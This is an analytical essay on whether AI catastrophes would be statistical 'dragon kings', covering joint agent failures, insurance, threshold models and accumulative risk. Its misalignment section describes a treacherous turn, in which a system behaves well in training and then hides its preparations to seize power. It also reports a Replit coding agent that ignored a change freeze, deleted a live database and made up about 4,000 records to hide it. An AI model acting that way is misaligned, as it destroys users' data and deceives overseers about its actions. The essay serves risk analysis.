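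Suppose that 100,000 businesses use AI agents, and that each has a 1 percent chance per year of a failure costing $100,000. If the failures are independent, they cost about $100 million a year in total, and the total seldom differs from that by more than 6 percent. Suppose there is also a 1 percent chance per year that a flaw in a shared model makes 30,000 of the businesses fail together. That would cost $3 billion, as much as 30 ordinary years. Twenty years of records would have an 82 percent chance of containing no such event.

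The sizes of these joint failures would cluster, because the providers' market shares would determine how many businesses each flaw reached. A shared model would also cause these failures, whereas independent failures have no such common cause. Joint failure is therefore the clearest candidate for a dragon king among the proposed AI mechanisms. An insurer could estimate its size from market shares without any record of past losses.

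Whether a test would flag the catastrophe as an outlier depends on how the insurer counts events. The flaw produces 30,000 ordinary losses and no outlier if each business's claim is a separate event, but one giant loss if the insurer merges claims with a common cause. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers define in their contracts when several losses count as a single event.

Joint failures could also spread from agent to agent when one acts on another's mistake. Such failures would be branching cascades, like disease outbreaks, and their sizes would not necessarily cluster.

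There are good reasons to expect joint failures to be smaller than the market shares imply. Trout and colleagues note that each provider runs several families of models with different weaknesses, and that most developers of AI applications keep a rival provider's model ready as a backup. Security researchers have also found most of the known flaws before anyone exploited them on a large scale. Backups work best against outages, which everyone notices, and help less when agents keep producing plausible but wrong results or when all current models share a weakness.

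Most joint failures would probably cause financial losses rather than deaths. Trout and colleagues compare them with the faulty CrowdStrike software update of 2024, which cost the United States tens of billions of dollars. They fear a second stage of amplification, in which insurers stop covering AI, businesses stop adopting it and investors sell. In their worst case, a disaster with $100 billion of direct damage reduces American output by several trillion dollars over five years. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers suddenly withdrew terrorism cover, which halted construction projects and grounded airlines until governments intervened.

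### Deliberate action by a misaligned system

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals that conflict with what people intended. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, summarizes the usual argument that a very capable misaligned system could be deadly. A highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, and nearly any goal would be easier to achieve if the system stayed switched on and removed obstacles, which may include people. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an AI told to make paper clips concludes that humans might turn it off and that their bodies contain useful atoms.

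Such a system might also hide its intentions. Grey and Segerie describe a "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well during training and reveals different priorities once it is powerful enough. If it acted only when it had at least a 90 percent chance of success, at least nine attempts in ten would end in near-total disaster. The failures might do very little damage. The sizes of these events would cluster near the largest possible, with almost none between that cluster and the small failures.

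A treacherous turn would therefore be a dragon king in the strictest sense, but it would not give the kind of warning that Sornette hopes for. Unlike rock cracking under load, a system that planned a treacherous turn would have a reason to conceal its preparations, so the absence of small incidents would be weak evidence that it was not preparing one.

The argument holds only if there are no smaller events of the same kind. A less capable or less patient system might act too early and fail in public. Trout and colleagues describe a coding agent at the software company Replit that had instructions to freeze all changes but deleted a live database and invented about 4,000 records to cover this up. If the same tendency causes both such an incident and an attempt to seize power, the two differ only in scale, and the larger one would be a black swan rather than a dragon king. Developers would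 also have many small failures to learn from before a large one.

Trout and colleagues report that successive models have scored better on tests of alignment, though reliability has improved more slowly than capability. Ord gives two reasons why learning from small failures might not be enough. If AI research accelerated, each new model could be so much more capable than the last that there would be no intermediate failures to learn from. A single misaligned system that helped with the research could also corrupt all its successors. He lists possible restrictions, including careful monitoring, limits on how much capability may rise in a month, and compulsory pauses at set levels. Restrictions that kept the steps between models small would make an early, visible failure more likely than a late, total one.

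### Why a threshold is not enough

Many accounts of AI catastrophe include a tipping point beyond which a system becomes dangerous. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, tries to connect such a threshold with the tail of the loss distribution. A parameter c, which might be computing power or the intensity of attacks on a system, varies at random. Below a critical value c₀ the loss is zero, and above it the system jumps to a dangerous state. Perrier's theorem states that, for a large loss y,

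P(loss > y) = P(c ≥ c₀ + η(y))

where η(y) is an offset that is assumed to shrink to zero as y grows. If so, limiting the chance of an extreme loss is nearly the same as limiting the chance of crossing the threshold.

The assumption cannot hold if the loss is always finite. As the offset vanishes, the right-hand side approaches the probability of crossing the threshold. That probability is above zero, so losses would exceed every finite size with that probability. The proof also contradicts the assumption, because it takes the loss to be proportional to (c − c₀)^q, where q is a positive constant, and derives an offset proportional to y^(1/q), which grows without limit as y increases.

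The threshold's effect on the tail of the losses depends on how the loss behaves just beyond it. If the loss rises gradually from zero, as in Perrier's derivation, a large loss requires a value of c far beyond the threshold, so the tail of the losses depends on the tail of c. In that case, a bell curve for c gives a loss tail thinner than any power law, and losses follow a power law only if c does.

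Perrier also allows a version in which the dangerous state diverges at the threshold, so that the loss is K × (c − c₀)^(−q) for some constant K. The largest losses then come from the narrowest crossings. The loss exceeds y only when c lies between c₀ and c₀ + (K/y)^(1/q). If f is the probability density of c at the threshold, then for large y

P(loss > y) ≈ f × (K/y)^(1/q)

This is a power law with α = 1/q, so even an infinitely sharp threshold produces no dragon king. The largest event comes from the same crossing process as the others.

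A third possibility is that crossing the threshold always takes the system to a state with a large but finite loss. Losses from these crossings then cluster around that size. They are dragon kings if smaller losses arise in some other way and follow a power law under which a loss that large would be very unlikely.

| Loss just beyond the threshold | Tail of the losses | Dragon king? |
|---|---|---|
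| Rises gradually from zero | Depends on the tail of c | Not from the threshold alone |
| Diverges | Power law with α = 1/q | No |
| Jumps to a large finite level | Cluster near that level | Yes, if ordinary losses are much smaller |

Perrier's model has no smaller losses of this kind, since the loss is zero below the threshold. Its example equation does not fit the argument either, because the argument needs a safe stable state below the threshold and the equation has one only above it. The practical advice still holds. Developers who can identify such a parameter should monitor it and keep it well away from the critical value, although Perrier does not specify what the parameter would be.

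### A catastrophe without a single event

Kasirzadeh contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, a sudden event such as an AI takeover, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller harms from AI gradually weaken society until some shock causes an irreversible collapse. The harms include misinformation, loss of privacy, unfair automated decisions, malicious use and economic disruption. Kasirzadeh compares the process to climate change, in which no single emission matters much.

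A simple model shows why tests of event sizes would miss a catastrophe that builds up from small disruptions. Suppose society has 100 points of resilience and collapses after losing 60. Each disruption costs one point, and every year society repairs a tenth of the accumulated loss. With five disruptions a year, the loss levels off at 50 points and society survives. With seven, the loss heads toward 70 and passes 60 after about 19 years. Every disruption is the same size, so the record of sizes never contains an outlier.

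The final shock might also be small. An analyst who attributed the whole collapse to it would record an enormous event with a minor cause and might call it a dragon king, while one who counted only the damage the shock did by itself would record an ordinary event. The useful measurements would be how often disruptions occur and how long society takes to recover from them. Sornette lists slower recovery among the symptoms of a system near a tipping point.

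The accumulative argument works only if damage builds up faster than people repair it, but people often learn from small harms. Trout and colleagues give the example of American anaesthetists, whose insurers pooled records of malpractice claims to find safer methods. Deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. Kasirzadeh explains how a collapse could happen but does not estimate the critical threshold for AI harms, so the account can't be used to judge how close a collapse is.

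### What Sornette expects from AI

Sornette's account of AI is less grim than the mechanisms above might suggest. In Peter Hinssen's 2026 interview, *Dragon Kings, AI and the Opportunity Hidden Inside Uncertainty*, Sornette names three dragon kings that he sees approaching: a stock market crash, a later economic payoff and a change in humanity's place in the world.

Sornette expects the crash because he regards the AI boom as a "social bubble", in which investors pay for real technology on the promise of quick riches. He would bet any amount on a serious crash and believes it is close, but he gives no date, so the forecast cannot be proven wrong. Analysts could easily test whether the crash was a dragon king by comparing it with thousands of earlier drawdowns. It would be a financial loss and need not involve harm done by an AI system.

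The gains would come from what the bubble leaves behind. During the dot-com boom, companies laid so much optical fibre that customers needed only about 5 percent of it at peak usage, and Google and Amazon later grew on that network. Sornette expects AI to follow a similar course, with the gains taking one or two decades to appear. The tests require an extreme event, and growth spread over 20 years would qualify only if the analyst defined a whole technological boom as one event. Only a handful of earlier booms would then be available for comparison.

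Humanity's place would change because people would no longer be the most intelligent beings on the planet. Sornette expects a "singularity" around 2050, give or take 20 years, and describes it as everything speeding up rather than as a catastrophe. This use of "dragon king" is much broader than the statistical one, because he names no measure of size and no smaller events of the same kind. An analyst would need both to test the claim.
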